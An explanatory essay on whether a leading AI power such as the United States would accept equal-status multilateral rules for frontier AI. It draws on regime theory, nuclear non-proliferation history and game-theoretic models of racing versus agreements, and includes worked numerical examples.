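# Why a leading AI power might accept equal-status multilateral rules for frontier AI

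## What does equal status mean in an international regime?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. A few companies do this work, most of them in the United States and China. Their systems could help people attack computer networks or design biological weapons, and some researchers fear that developers will lose control of the systems altogether. These dangers all cross borders, so much recent writing on AI policy discusses what rules states could agree on.

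The leading power is the state whose companies or agencies are ahead in frontier AI (in late 2026, the United States). It has the most to lose from rules that give every state the same vote and the same limits. Its consent also matters most, because a regime without the main developer of frontier AI would govern very little. The weaker members are the other states that belong to the regime or have been invited to join it. They have less capability, so equal status is much more attractive to them.

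How much a leading power gives up by accepting equal status depends on what the rules cover, and the proposals range widely. The most drastic would limit training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed maximum. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), such a cap also requires moving large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, having inspectors track new chips from the factory, and restricting research that would get around the limit. Testing before release would be milder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for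 AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes national rules that would require notice of a planned training run, then a risk assessment, then independent tests before regulators decide on release, all overseen by an international agency. Of the eight proposed agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven include on-site inspectors at data centres, but only four would make developers get an authority's approval before training. For incident reporting, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists cross-border risk notices, case sharing and joint exercises among its indicators of coordinated governance. States could also develop frontier AI together, as in Belfield's plan for a joint project of the United States, its allies and companies.

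A leading power could report accidents on the same terms as everyone else with little effect on its position, but a training cap would affect it much more. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own treaty.

### Multilateral rules and bilateral deals

A leading power that wants something from other states can also pursue it without a common regime. It can act alone or strike bilateral deals, which are agreements between two states whose terms may differ from one partner to the next. In *Multilateralism* (1992), the political scientist John Gerard Ruggie argued that the number of parties does not capture the important difference between bilateral and multilateral arrangements, and he used the trade policy of Nazi Germany as his example.

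From 1934, the German official Hjalmar Schacht ran a system in which Germany agreed separately with each trading partner on which goods to exchange, in what quantities and at what prices. Germany often bought more from a partner than it sold, then made the partner spend the difference in Germany, sometimes on goods with deliberately inflated prices. Most of the partners were smaller and weaker states in east central Europe, the Balkans and Latin America. The scheme coordinated trade among far more than three countries and could have been extended to the whole world, but it would still have consisted of separate bargains between Germany and each partner.

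The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade regime, worked differently. Its members also negotiated many tariffs in pairs, but under its most-favoured-nation rule, a tariff cut that one member granted another applied to all the other members too. Ruggie's definition therefore emphasizes the kind of rule. A multilateral institution coordinates relations among three or more states through "generalized" principles of conduct, which specify how to act in a class of cases, regardless of the parties' particular interests or the pressures of the moment.

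He makes the same distinction with an example from security. In an ordinary alliance, state A promises to help B if C attacks. In a collective security system, A also promises to help C if B attacks, so it cannot know in advance which state it will have to help.

According to Ruggie, it follows from this definition that members treat the matter in question as indivisible, so that an attack on one counts as an attack on all. They also come to expect what the political scientist Robert Keohane called diffuse reciprocity, meaning benefits that roughly even out across the group over time. Bilateral deals rely instead on specific reciprocity, where each side balances what it gives its partner against what it gets back. In AI, a bilateral deal might trade a shipment of chips for a promise not to resell them. A state in a multilateral regime would open its data centres to inspectors this year, get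 nothing specific in return, and count on the other members' openness to make up for it later. Because this is a lot to ask of states, Ruggie expected the multilateral form to be rarer than its alternatives.

Under this definition, an AI treaty between the United States and China alone would be bilateral, because a multilateral regime needs at least three states and general rules that apply to all of them. The treaty would still be a regime in the usual sense of shared principles, rules and procedures, and it could have detailed rules, inspectors and a secretariat.

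Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applied Ruggie's definition to AI diplomacy up to mid-2025. Companies and civil society groups took part in many of the forums, but states still controlled the agenda and the outcomes. Those outcomes were soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. Strong states can easily accept equal status with weak ones under such commitments, because neither is legally bound.

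A multilateral regime can have general rules without giving its members equal status, though. Ruggie remarked that regimes are often highly asymmetrical, and he counted the nuclear non-proliferation regime among the successes of multilateralism, although it divides its members into two classes with different duties.

### Four kinds of equality

Equal status can refer to votes, constraints, inspection or the right to leave. States have combined these kinds of equality in almost every way, so a leading power that rejects one may accept the others.

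An equal vote means that each member has one vote of the same weight. The fifteen members of the UN Security Council formally have equal votes, and nine votes carry a decision. But as the United Nations' *Voting System* page explains, any one of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision that goes beyond procedure by voting against it. This power to block what the other members support is called a veto. Other bodies use weighted voting, which gives members unequal numbers of votes, for example in line with the money each contributes. The World Bank's page *United States* put the American share at 16.05 percent of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm on 1 April 2026.

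Equal constraints are the same limits on every member, including the leading power. They can exist without equal votes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits all its parties from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. But amendments require a majority that includes all three Original Parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, which gave each of them a veto over changes to the treaty.

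The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, or NPT, has the opposite defect. Any state may join, but the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline, while all other parties promise never to make or acquire the weapons. A treaty can also place greater duties on stronger states. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the UN climate convention as a model for AI talks, and that convention combines equal participation with "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries must do more.

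Equal exposure to inspection means that inspectors may look at every member's facilities on the same terms. The NPT fails here too, because it obliges only the states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 does better, even though its members have unequal votes. According to the U.S. Antarctic Program's *The Antarctic Treaty*, 29 countries vote at its meetings while the other parties attend without a vote. All stations are open to inspection at any time, whoever runs them, though only the voting states may send inspectors. In AI, the same inspection rule would be harder on the state with more to hide from competitors. Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their treaty could leak sensitive information, and most of the secrets worth stealing are in the leading power's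 data centres. Limits and inspections usually come together, and a state is fully under equal constraint when it accepts both on the same terms as everyone else.

The right to leave a regime can be as unequal as voting power, though it gets less attention. The World Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement* give every member the same right to withdraw at any time by written notice, effective the day the notice arrives, however few votes the member has. The NPT also lets every party withdraw, on three months' notice, if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

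The World Health Organization is the reverse case, because its members have equal votes but unequal rights to leave. Each member has one vote in its assembly. The drafters of its constitution deliberately left out a withdrawal clause, as the lawyer Giulia Bosi recounts in Völkerrechtsblog's *Can the US Leave the WHO?* (2026). But when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved a right to leave on one year's notice, and the assembly accepted this. It is therefore the only member whose right to leave nobody disputes. A United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2025), accordingly set 22 January 2026 as the date of the American withdrawal. When Argentina tried to follow, the other members merely "noted" its letter in May 2026 and resolved that no further action was desirable, TAG24 reported in *Argentina takes another big step in WHO withdrawal* (2026). They had used the same wording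 in 1950 for a group of states, including the Soviet Union, that had declared their withdrawal and later returned.

An AI treaty would have to settle expressly whether members can withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no withdrawal clause gives no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects states to insist on a right to withdraw, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change faster than their views in other fields. Finke proposes four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members could react before an outsider with newly bought chips caught up with them.

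### Equality in law and influence in practice

Legal equality means that states have the same standing under the rules, and it is the official doctrine of international law. The United Nations Charter is based on the sovereign equality of its members and gives each one vote in the General Assembly. But the Charter does not treat members equally in every respect. The Assembly can expel a member that persistently violates the Charter's principles only if the Security Council recommends it, so a permanent member can veto its own expulsion.

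A state's real influence, meaning its ability to get the outcomes it wants, can be larger or smaller than its formal share of the votes. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites evidence that the United States has much more power in the International Monetary Fund than its share of the votes. Major decisions there need 85 percent of the votes, so a member with more than 15 percent can block them alone, and only the United States has that many. Yet the paper also finds that the American score on a power index, a measure of how often a member's vote decides the result, falls steeply as the required majority rises. A higher required majority also makes it easier for small groups of other states to block decisions, so the American veto does not ensure that the United States can get the decisions it wants.

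Money and size matter even where votes are equal. When the United States left the WHO, it owed at least $133 million, Bosi reports, and the organisation had no means of making it pay. The assembly could have suspended its vote, but that threat was weak against a state that was already leaving. The WHO also lost one of its largest contributors, whereas Argentina had paid very little.

The worry about influence is greatest with a supranational body, which can bind its members without each member's consent. Few international organisations have this power. The Security Council has it over 188 UN members, but not over the five that hold a veto. In AI, such a body might decide when to loosen training limits. Finke thinks states would see even a council of scientific experts with that task as a limit on their sovereignty, and would be less willing to join.

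A strong state may still have reasons for self-binding, which means giving up some freedom of action so that others can trust its future conduct. It may also have reasons for domestic signalling, which means using an international commitment, or an outside body's approval, to show voters or legislators that its policy is sound. A government has to weigh these gains against its outside option, which is what it can expect to get if it stays out of an agreement or leaves it. A state with a good outside option can make a credible exit threat, which is a threat to leave or to refuse to join unless the terms improve. Weaker members can make such threats too, and the leading power may need something that only they can give.

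## When does a leading power do better alone or through separate deals?

How well a leading power can do without multilateral rules depends heavily on the size of its lead. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. The figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

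Estimates of the US lead over China shifted considerably during 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. In a widely used ranking of text models, it placed above the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might have collapsed. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier systems at cyber tasks.

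In October, as The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported, Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of only 3 percent in benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single test, and there is no obvious way to turn it into months. By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* thought it could reach nine months, because Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American labs had made distillation harder. (Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.)

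President Trump's estimate is larger than any of these. After a summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, he put the lead at a year or more, perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He ruled out slowing down and did not want to share either, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

### Slowing down without a treaty

A lead can also give a country time to be cautious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that democracies can slow AI development by about as much as their companies are ahead, but that if they slow by more, Chinese projects will overtake them. On this view, the leading power can use that time for testing and safeguards without anyone's permission. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, and supports slowing down.

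ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the American lead is larger than it looks. It puts China six to seven months behind, but thirteen to fourteen months behind if Chinese labs could not learn from American ones. Chinese labs distil American models, copy efficiency gains that others have proven, and train on the same specialised datasets at lower cost. Suppose this is worth six months of progress, and American labs hold each new model back for an extra six months of testing. Chinese labs would then go about six months without new American models to learn from, so the gap may barely change. If that is right, a leading power can get some extra safety from domestic regulation alone, without an agreement with China.

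But holding models back does not affect what the other side builds in the meantime, and the leader has to be willing to give up some of its lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead is always better. A government that thinks this way will not slow down alone or accept a common limit.

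### A model of the decision to join

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the choice into a small game. Their main subject is a proposed security processor for AI chips, which could prove how a chip has been used or stop it from breaking agreed rules. The game asks whether states would stick to an agreement that relied on such chips. It has two players, both major powers or blocs, and each can keep the agreement or break it in secret. Once one side detects a violation, both drop the limits and race. The model uses four quantities:

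- U(C) is the value of the agreement when both sides keep it, set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, measured against U(C). If U(W) is 2, a state values technological dominance twice as highly as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as loss of control over AI systems or a war between the racing powers.
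- P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect.

Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state that defects first can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D), and the agreement is stable as long as this comes to less than 1 for both sides. It follows that if P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), racing does not pay even for a state that is certain to win. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/U(W), which does not fit its own inequality.)

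Aarne and Petrie treat joining the agreement as another round of the same game, except that one player starts ahead and is therefore more likely to win. Suppose the leader has a 0.8 chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 0.2. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the value of winning. The leader does better by joining only if winning is worth less than 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as much as the agreement. The table gives the break-even value for other leads and risk levels.

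| Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk 5% | Disaster risk 20% | Disaster risk 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.11 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 80% | 1.32 | 1.56 | 2.08 |
| 95% | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.75 |

A leader that is almost sure to win and sees little danger joins only if it values winning barely more than the agreement. Two evenly matched rivals who both fear disaster would join even if they valued winning three times as much as the agreement. The model has no rule for converting months of lead into a chance of winning, so choosing a row of the table takes judgment. A president who thinks the lead is a year or two will pick a lower row than one who thinks it is seven months.

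The value of winning, U(W), is even harder to estimate. Aarne and Petrie reckon it would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, and close to 1 if states cared little for gains beyond what they already hold. They settle on a value of at most 1.5 and a disaster risk of at least 10 percent, and conclude that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might plausibly join. At exactly those values, though, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, which is more than 1, so that leader would stay out. It would join if the risk were above about 17 percent, or if it valued winning a little less. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", quoted from Reuters in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), suggests a U(W) much higher than 1.5.

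The model values losing at 0, but Aarne and Petrie concede that states would rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI, so losing should count for more. This changes little for a leader, because it rarely loses. If defeat is worth 0.3, the break-even value in the example falls from 1.56 to 1.49. The assumption that the agreement removes all the danger matters more. With a 10 percent risk of disaster even under the agreement, the break-even value falls from 1.56 to 1.41.

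Treating the disaster risk as fixed is a bigger problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chance of disaster depends heavily on how developers train their models, what safeguards they use, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. A government could then argue that a long lead gives its companies time to be careful. A longer lead would raise the chance of winning and lower the chance of disaster, and both favour staying out of an agreement. In a close race, the same reasoning favours joining one, since neither side has time to spare.

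### Unequal agreements

The value of 1 for both sides assumes what Aarne and Petrie call a very equal agreement. They write that if the leader is not interested in that, the weaker side could offer concessions until the leader values the agreement more than racing.

Their formula also shows when there is room for such a bargain. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 percent, the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, and the prize is worth 2. Racing is then worth 1.28 to the leader and 0.32 to the laggard, or 1.6 in total, while the agreement is worth 2 in total. If value can move between the two sides without loss, a deal that gives the leader 1.4 and the laggard 0.6 is better for both than a race. At this level of risk, such a deal exists whenever the prize is worth less than 2.5. If the prize is worth between 1.56 and 2.5, the leader rejects equal terms but would sign an unequal agreement.

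Below 1.56, the leader would accept equal terms if it had to, but it could still hold out for better ones. In many cases, therefore, a leading power in the model has a reason to sign an agreement but no reason to prefer an equal one.

A concession could be part of the AI rules, such as stricter inspection of Chinese data centres than of American ones, or a lower training limit for everyone except the leader. It could also come from another field, such as tariffs or mineral exports. Only a concession from another field is compatible with equal constraint, because the AI rules would stay the same for both sides.

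### One treaty or many deals

A leading power that wants limits on other states' AI work can seek them through one multilateral treaty or through separate deals. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* compares the costs of each for a "founder", the state that organises a regime and compensates others for taking part. A multilateral treaty offers everyone the same terms, so those terms must be generous enough for the state that finds compliance hardest. All the others get more than they needed to join, an excess the paper calls the member surplus. Separate deals avoid this surplus because each state gets just enough to join. But each deal adds transaction costs, which are the costs of negotiating and drafting it, monitoring compliance and settling disputes.

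Suppose five states would accept limits on AI in return for benefits worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and each agreement costs the leading power 3 to negotiate and run. One treaty for all five would cost 103, because equal terms would give every state 20. Five separate deals would cost 45. A treaty for the first four and a separate deal for the fifth would cost less than either, at 42. The leading power could also leave out the fifth state and pay only 19. If the fifth state needed only 4, a single treaty would be cheaper than separate deals, at 23 compared with 29.

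Thompson and Verdier model this trade-off formally. They predict multilateral treaties where only transaction costs are high, bilateral treaties where only the member surplus is high, and a mixture where both are high. The surplus is large when compliance costs differ widely between states and when the activity does a lot of harm across borders. They also expect mixed regimes to leave out the most states. Their illustrations are human rights (multilateral), foreign investment (bilateral), and trade and climate (mixed).

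Frontier AI seems to belong with trade and climate. A training cap would burden the United States and China heavily but barely affect most other states, which train no frontier models. The dangers cross borders, and monitoring would be hard. So the theory points to a broad, undemanding treaty with special deals on top. It also suggests leaving out the states that are hardest to bring in, but here that would mean China, and a regime without the second-largest developer would do little about the risks.

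Transaction costs may also matter less in AI than in the general theory. Thompson and Verdier note that 100 countries would need 4,950 agreements to cover every pair. A leading power that makes only its own deals needs 99, or fewer if it cares only about the states with advanced chips or large data centres.

Uniform rules do have an advantage when the founder cannot tell what each state needs. In separate talks, every partner then has a reason to claim that compliance would hurt it badly, so the founder ends up giving all of them the most generous terms and also has to conduct many negotiations. Under a single offer, states join or stay out, and nobody has to find out how much compliance would really hurt each one. This could matter a good deal for AI because governments keep much of their AI work secret.

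In Thompson and Verdier's model, the founder pays others to change their behaviour, but its own behaviour is not part of the bargain. The model can therefore explain equal terms among the weaker members, but not why the founder, here the leading power, would accept the same constraints.

### Bribes and threats in the nuclear regime

The nuclear non-proliferation regime shows how a general treaty and separate deals can work together. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the nuclear powers as a cartel that wanted other countries to give up nuclear weapons. The treaty offered those countries access to peaceful nuclear technology and threatened states that cheated. Suppliers could cut off states that refused to join.

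For countries with little to gain from nuclear weapons, this was enough. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco were among those that ratified quickly. Sweden could have built weapons fairly easily, but it did not want to as long as West Germany did not build them.

A second group of states wanted more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered. Members of NATO and the Soviet bloc had the protection of a superpower's arsenal. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have given it plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction there. It also promised to keep American troops in South Korea, and the French deal collapsed. Later, American mediation and money helped bring Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan into the treaty without nuclear weapons.

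No offer was enough for a third group of states. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, while North Korea joined and then renounced the treaty. In Verdier's model, these are the states with the most intense local rivalries, and the cartel does better by excluding and punishing them than by offering enough to win their consent. Harsher penalties for staying out also bring in more reluctant members in the model. These members are more tempted to cheat, so the penalties for cheating have to rise too.

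The United States and the Soviet Union could do all this partly because they had a practical monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977. The treaty let countries outside it buy nuclear material under weaker inspections, but the two suppliers closed this loophole by demanding full inspections from every customer. Advanced chips could play a similar role in AI, at least while a few countries control their supply.

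Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept their own promise to pursue disarmament. This precedent is attractive to a leading AI power because most of the world accepted limits that the strongest states did not.

### Why larger leaders discriminate

*Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from some theorists, who have argued that one dominant state makes the world economy more open because it has both the means and the motive to keep markets working. In the paper's model, a hegemon (the largest state) and smaller states contribute effort to a common good. The hegemon decides how much effort to demand and which states to include. Under an open regime, even states that contribute nothing enjoy the benefits, and the only way to punish a shirker is to suspend cooperation for a while. Under a discriminatory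 regime, the hegemon shuts non-contributors out, at some loss to itself.

In the open regime, larger hegemons demand more effort and keep fewer partners. Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of imaginary state systems, in which the hegemon's size ranged from about a third to half the combined size of all other states. In worlds with many small states, participants' share of those states' combined size fell from 44 to 32 percent as the hegemon grew.

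They then prove that, for any given cost of exclusion, a large enough hegemon prefers to discriminate. One reason is that a larger hegemon wants more intensive cooperation, so more states drop out and benefit without contributing. The other is that its threat to suspend cooperation becomes less believable as it grows, because small partners matter less to it. If it can exclude states instead, all of them have a reason to contribute.

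American policy after 1945 looks like a counterexample, since the United States was dominant and built multilateral institutions anyway. Stone and colleagues argue that this was because of the Cold War. Washington needed prosperous allies against the Soviet Union, and pressing them one by one for better terms would have harmed its own security too much. By the same logic, rivalry with China could push the United States towards equal terms with its allies today, but this logic does much less to explain why it would accept equal terms with China.

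Some benefits that an AI regime could provide are harder to withhold than others. Access to chips and models is easy to deny, so a dominant state can use it to reward each partner separately. Protection from a runaway AI system is closer to climate protection, because an agreement that prevents the accident makes everyone safer, including states that refused to sign. The model therefore suggests that a dominant state would discriminate among partners over access but favor a more open regime for the gravest risks.

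Stone and colleagues assume that every contributor, including the hegemon, makes the same effort relative to its capacity. This assumption favours equality from the start. They defend it as the usual practice in international agreements, but admit that the hegemon would do better if it could set each country's contribution separately.

A strong state can also make staying out of an arrangement worse for everyone else. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber called this "go-it-alone power" in *Ruling the World* (2000). When some states set up an arrangement that suits them, the others can no longer keep the earlier situation. They may then join freely because staying out would be worse, even if joining leaves them worse off than before the arrangement existed. Gruber argued that Mexico sought a North American trade agreement partly because the United States and Canada had already made one between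 themselves.

The United States could form a club with a few allies, share models and chips within it, and let other states apply to join on its terms. That could work well with states that depend on American technology, but it would work less well with China, which trains its own models and could keep doing so outside the club.

### The argument against binding AI treaties

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, welcome talks between countries but think it would be foolish for the United States to accept binding limits on its AI industry. They argue that American leadership in AI is a source of national security and that rivals would use any pause to catch up. They expect authoritarian states to break their promises whenever their security or prosperity is at stake. They add that because countries disagree about what a "safe" or "aligned" system is, a global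 standard might let foreign governments restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.

Verification is central to their argument. Nuclear treaties can be monitored because the weapons need rare and bulky materials. They argue that checking an AI treaty would probably require deep access to models, data and code that no company or government would give. They also expected more countries to be able to afford frontier training as its costs fell.

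So far, events have not supported their last point. According to Qian, the supply of advanced chips and memory was still the main constraint on China's computing power in December 2026. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. The security processors that Aarne and Petrie propose might also let a state prove it had kept to a limit while revealing less about its models, but nobody has yet built a version that rival powers would trust.

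Even good verification would not solve the problem of cheating. If chips only report violations, the other side can respond quickly, which keeps the first cheater's chance of winning near 50 percent. But both sides would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips, and a breakdown could set off a sudden race. If chips enforce the rules themselves, cheating is harder, but a state that found a way around the controls would gain more because its rivals would still be bound.

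McBride and Thierer doubt that AI will create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and they treat falling behind as the main danger. In the model, this amounts to setting P(doom) close to zero. If an agreement that prevents a race is worth 1, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning then refuses equal terms whenever winning is worth more than 1.25. The most important reply is that a race that ends in catastrophe has no winner, so at a disaster risk of 40 percent the same leader would accept equal terms until winning is worth more than 2.08. This reply fails if China is certain to cheat, because the agreement then doesn't prevent a race and is no longer worth 1 to anybody.

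### When the case for staying out fails

A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning does better under an equal agreement than by racing if the risk of disaster from racing exceeds 17 percent, assuming winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement. That threshold rises to 38 percent if winning is worth twice as much, and to 58 percent if it is worth three times as much. Expert estimates do not clearly reach even the lowest threshold. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10 percent for a world without coordination.

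A government's own belief about the risk matters more than the survey, and it can change quickly after a crisis. Finke says President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or more. At a risk of one in three, the leader in the example would accept equality if winning was worth less than about 1.88. Finke credits such beliefs with making states accept international nuclear inspections that would otherwise have seemed too burdensome or intrusive. Yet those inspections bound only the states without nuclear weapons, so fear of disaster can still produce an unequal treaty.

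The leader has reason to accept equal terms only if unequal ones would leave it worse off, and the risk of cheating can make that happen. Suppose again that the disaster risk is 20 percent, the leader's chance of winning is 80 percent, and winning is worth 1.5. Racing is worth only 0.24 to the weaker side, so the leader could try to offer it a deal worth little more than that. But if a secret violation would raise the weaker side's chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent, cheating is worth 0.6 to that side, and any deal worth less gives it a reason to cheat. The leader therefore has to offer much better terms than the other side's weakness alone would suggest, and the harder violations are to detect, the better those terms must be.

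Separate deals lose their advantage when the leader needs many partners whose true costs it cannot see, or when it cannot keep outsiders from sharing the benefits. They also depend on partners not bargaining as a group. Thompson and Verdier assume that no group of states can organise a joint response to the founding state's offer, so each can only accept or reject it. If weaker states control something the leader needs and can agree to withhold it together, the leader can no longer secure their consent one at a time.

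## How can weaker states win equal terms by threatening to leave or stay out?

A state that relies on a leading power's technology has to worry that the leading power will exploit that dependence. Suppose a government runs its hospitals, tax office and army on American AI models. Once it has retrained its staff and rebuilt its software around them, switching is expensive, and the American side can raise prices or make access to the newest models depend on political favours. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The state has less bargaining power once it has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship.

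Weaker states that expect the leading power to exploit them can buy less from it, pay for a second supplier, keep foreign inspectors out of their data centres, or refuse to join at all. These choices hurt the leading power too, because it loses customers and research partners. If the arrangement is meant to limit dangerous AI work, the leading power also loses help with tracking chips and finding hidden training runs. If the losses are large enough, it gains by accepting rules that stop it from exploiting its partners, because partners who trust the rules will commit more.

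Holding back also hurts the state that does it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between dependency and weakness for mid-sized economies. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier could copy their data, degrade the service or cut it off. If they limit adoption to avoid this, they may fall behind in productivity, science and military power.

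### A worked illustration

Suppose a leading power and its partners could gain 100 in total from full cooperation on AI (the numbers are invented). If the leader controls the rules, the partners hold back and the total is only 60. The leader takes 70 percent of that, or 42, and the partners get 18. Under equal rules, the partners commit fully and the leader takes half of the 100, or 50. The leader therefore gains 8 more under equal rules, even though its share is smaller.

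The result reverses if the partners hold back less or if the leader can take a larger share.

| Total gain under the leader's rules | Leader's share | Leader's gain | Better for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | 42 | Equal rules (50) |
| 75 | 70% | 52.5 | Its own rules |
| 60 | 85% | 51 | Its own rules |
| 45 | 85% | 38 | Equal rules (50) |

With a 70 percent share, the leader prefers its own rules whenever the total exceeds about 71. The partners therefore have to withhold at least 29 of the possible 100 before the leader prefers equal rules. The leader also keeps its own rules if setting up the equal regime reduces its payoff by more than 8.

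The leader could also offer rules that bind it but still favour it. If a reliable promise of 35 were enough to make the partners commit fully, the leader would keep 65. So the fear of exploitation can explain why a leader would bind itself, but not why the terms would be equal. To get equal terms, the partners also need enough bargaining power to refuse the 35.

### Strategic restraint

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) uses similar reasoning to explain what states do after winning a major war. The winner can dominate the weaker states, abandon them to their disputes, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. The last option requires convincing them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It can do this through what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint, which means accepting institutions that limit how it uses its power. In return, the weaker states commit themselves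 to an order that suits the leader and may outlast the peak of its power. Losing a dispute becomes less dangerous for them because the winner cannot use one victory to gain a permanent advantage.

Ikenberry expects a wider gap in power to make this bargain more attractive to both sides, because the leader can more easily give up short-term gains and the weaker states have more to fear without an agreement. He also expects democracies to be better at making it, because institutions that tie democracies together are harder to abandon.

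Ikenberry's main case is the United States after 1945, which helped found the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank) at the height of its power. But he also notes that the United States tried to bind other states to these institutions while keeping itself as free as possible. The weaker states got protection against the worst uses of American power, but this fell well short of equality.

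He finds it puzzling that they agreed so early, since states that expected American power to decline could have waited for a better deal. But in AI, states that expect the American lead to grow may do better to bargain soon, while they still have something to withhold.

Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of strategic restraint but doubted that "binding institutions" such as NATO and the World Trade Organization restrain powerful states as much as Ikenberry claims. The doubt is reasonable, since states powerful enough to need such restraints can often escape them. Ikenberry (2019) himself later described the first Trump administration's policy as a "radical assault" on the postwar order.

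In AI, a leader could bind itself with hardware as well as promises. Forethought, a research group, has sketched an international project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for all of them. The project would also encrypt its models and split them among the founders, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. If the US government tried to seize the project, it would therefore risk losing the data centres and the use of the models. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

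### When a leader prefers rules to power

*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025), a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, formally models this choice in world trade. In each period, one country leads and chooses between a power-based regime, where large countries use their weight in bargaining, and a rules-based regime that restrains them. The leader must give something up to create rules, but not to drop them. The next leader, which may be a different country, inherits the existing regime.

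Whether a leader prefers rules depends on how weaker countries react to its power. Without rules, the partners of a "dominant" leader get worse terms but still deal with it. A "hegemon" is so strong that, without rules, its partners expect dealing with it to leave them worse off than having no agreement, so they stay out. In the paper's numerical example, each of two countries gets 1 under rules. If a dominant leader chooses power instead, it gets 1.1 and the other country gets 0.8. If a hegemon chooses power, both get 0. Only the hegemon gains at once from rules, because only its partners would otherwise refuse to take part.

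In Stone, Slantchev and London's model, a large hegemon prefers to discriminate, but the weaker states want to be inside the regime. Carvalho and colleagues assume instead that a hegemon's partners would rather stay out than be exploited. Which model fits AI therefore depends on how well other states can manage without American technology.

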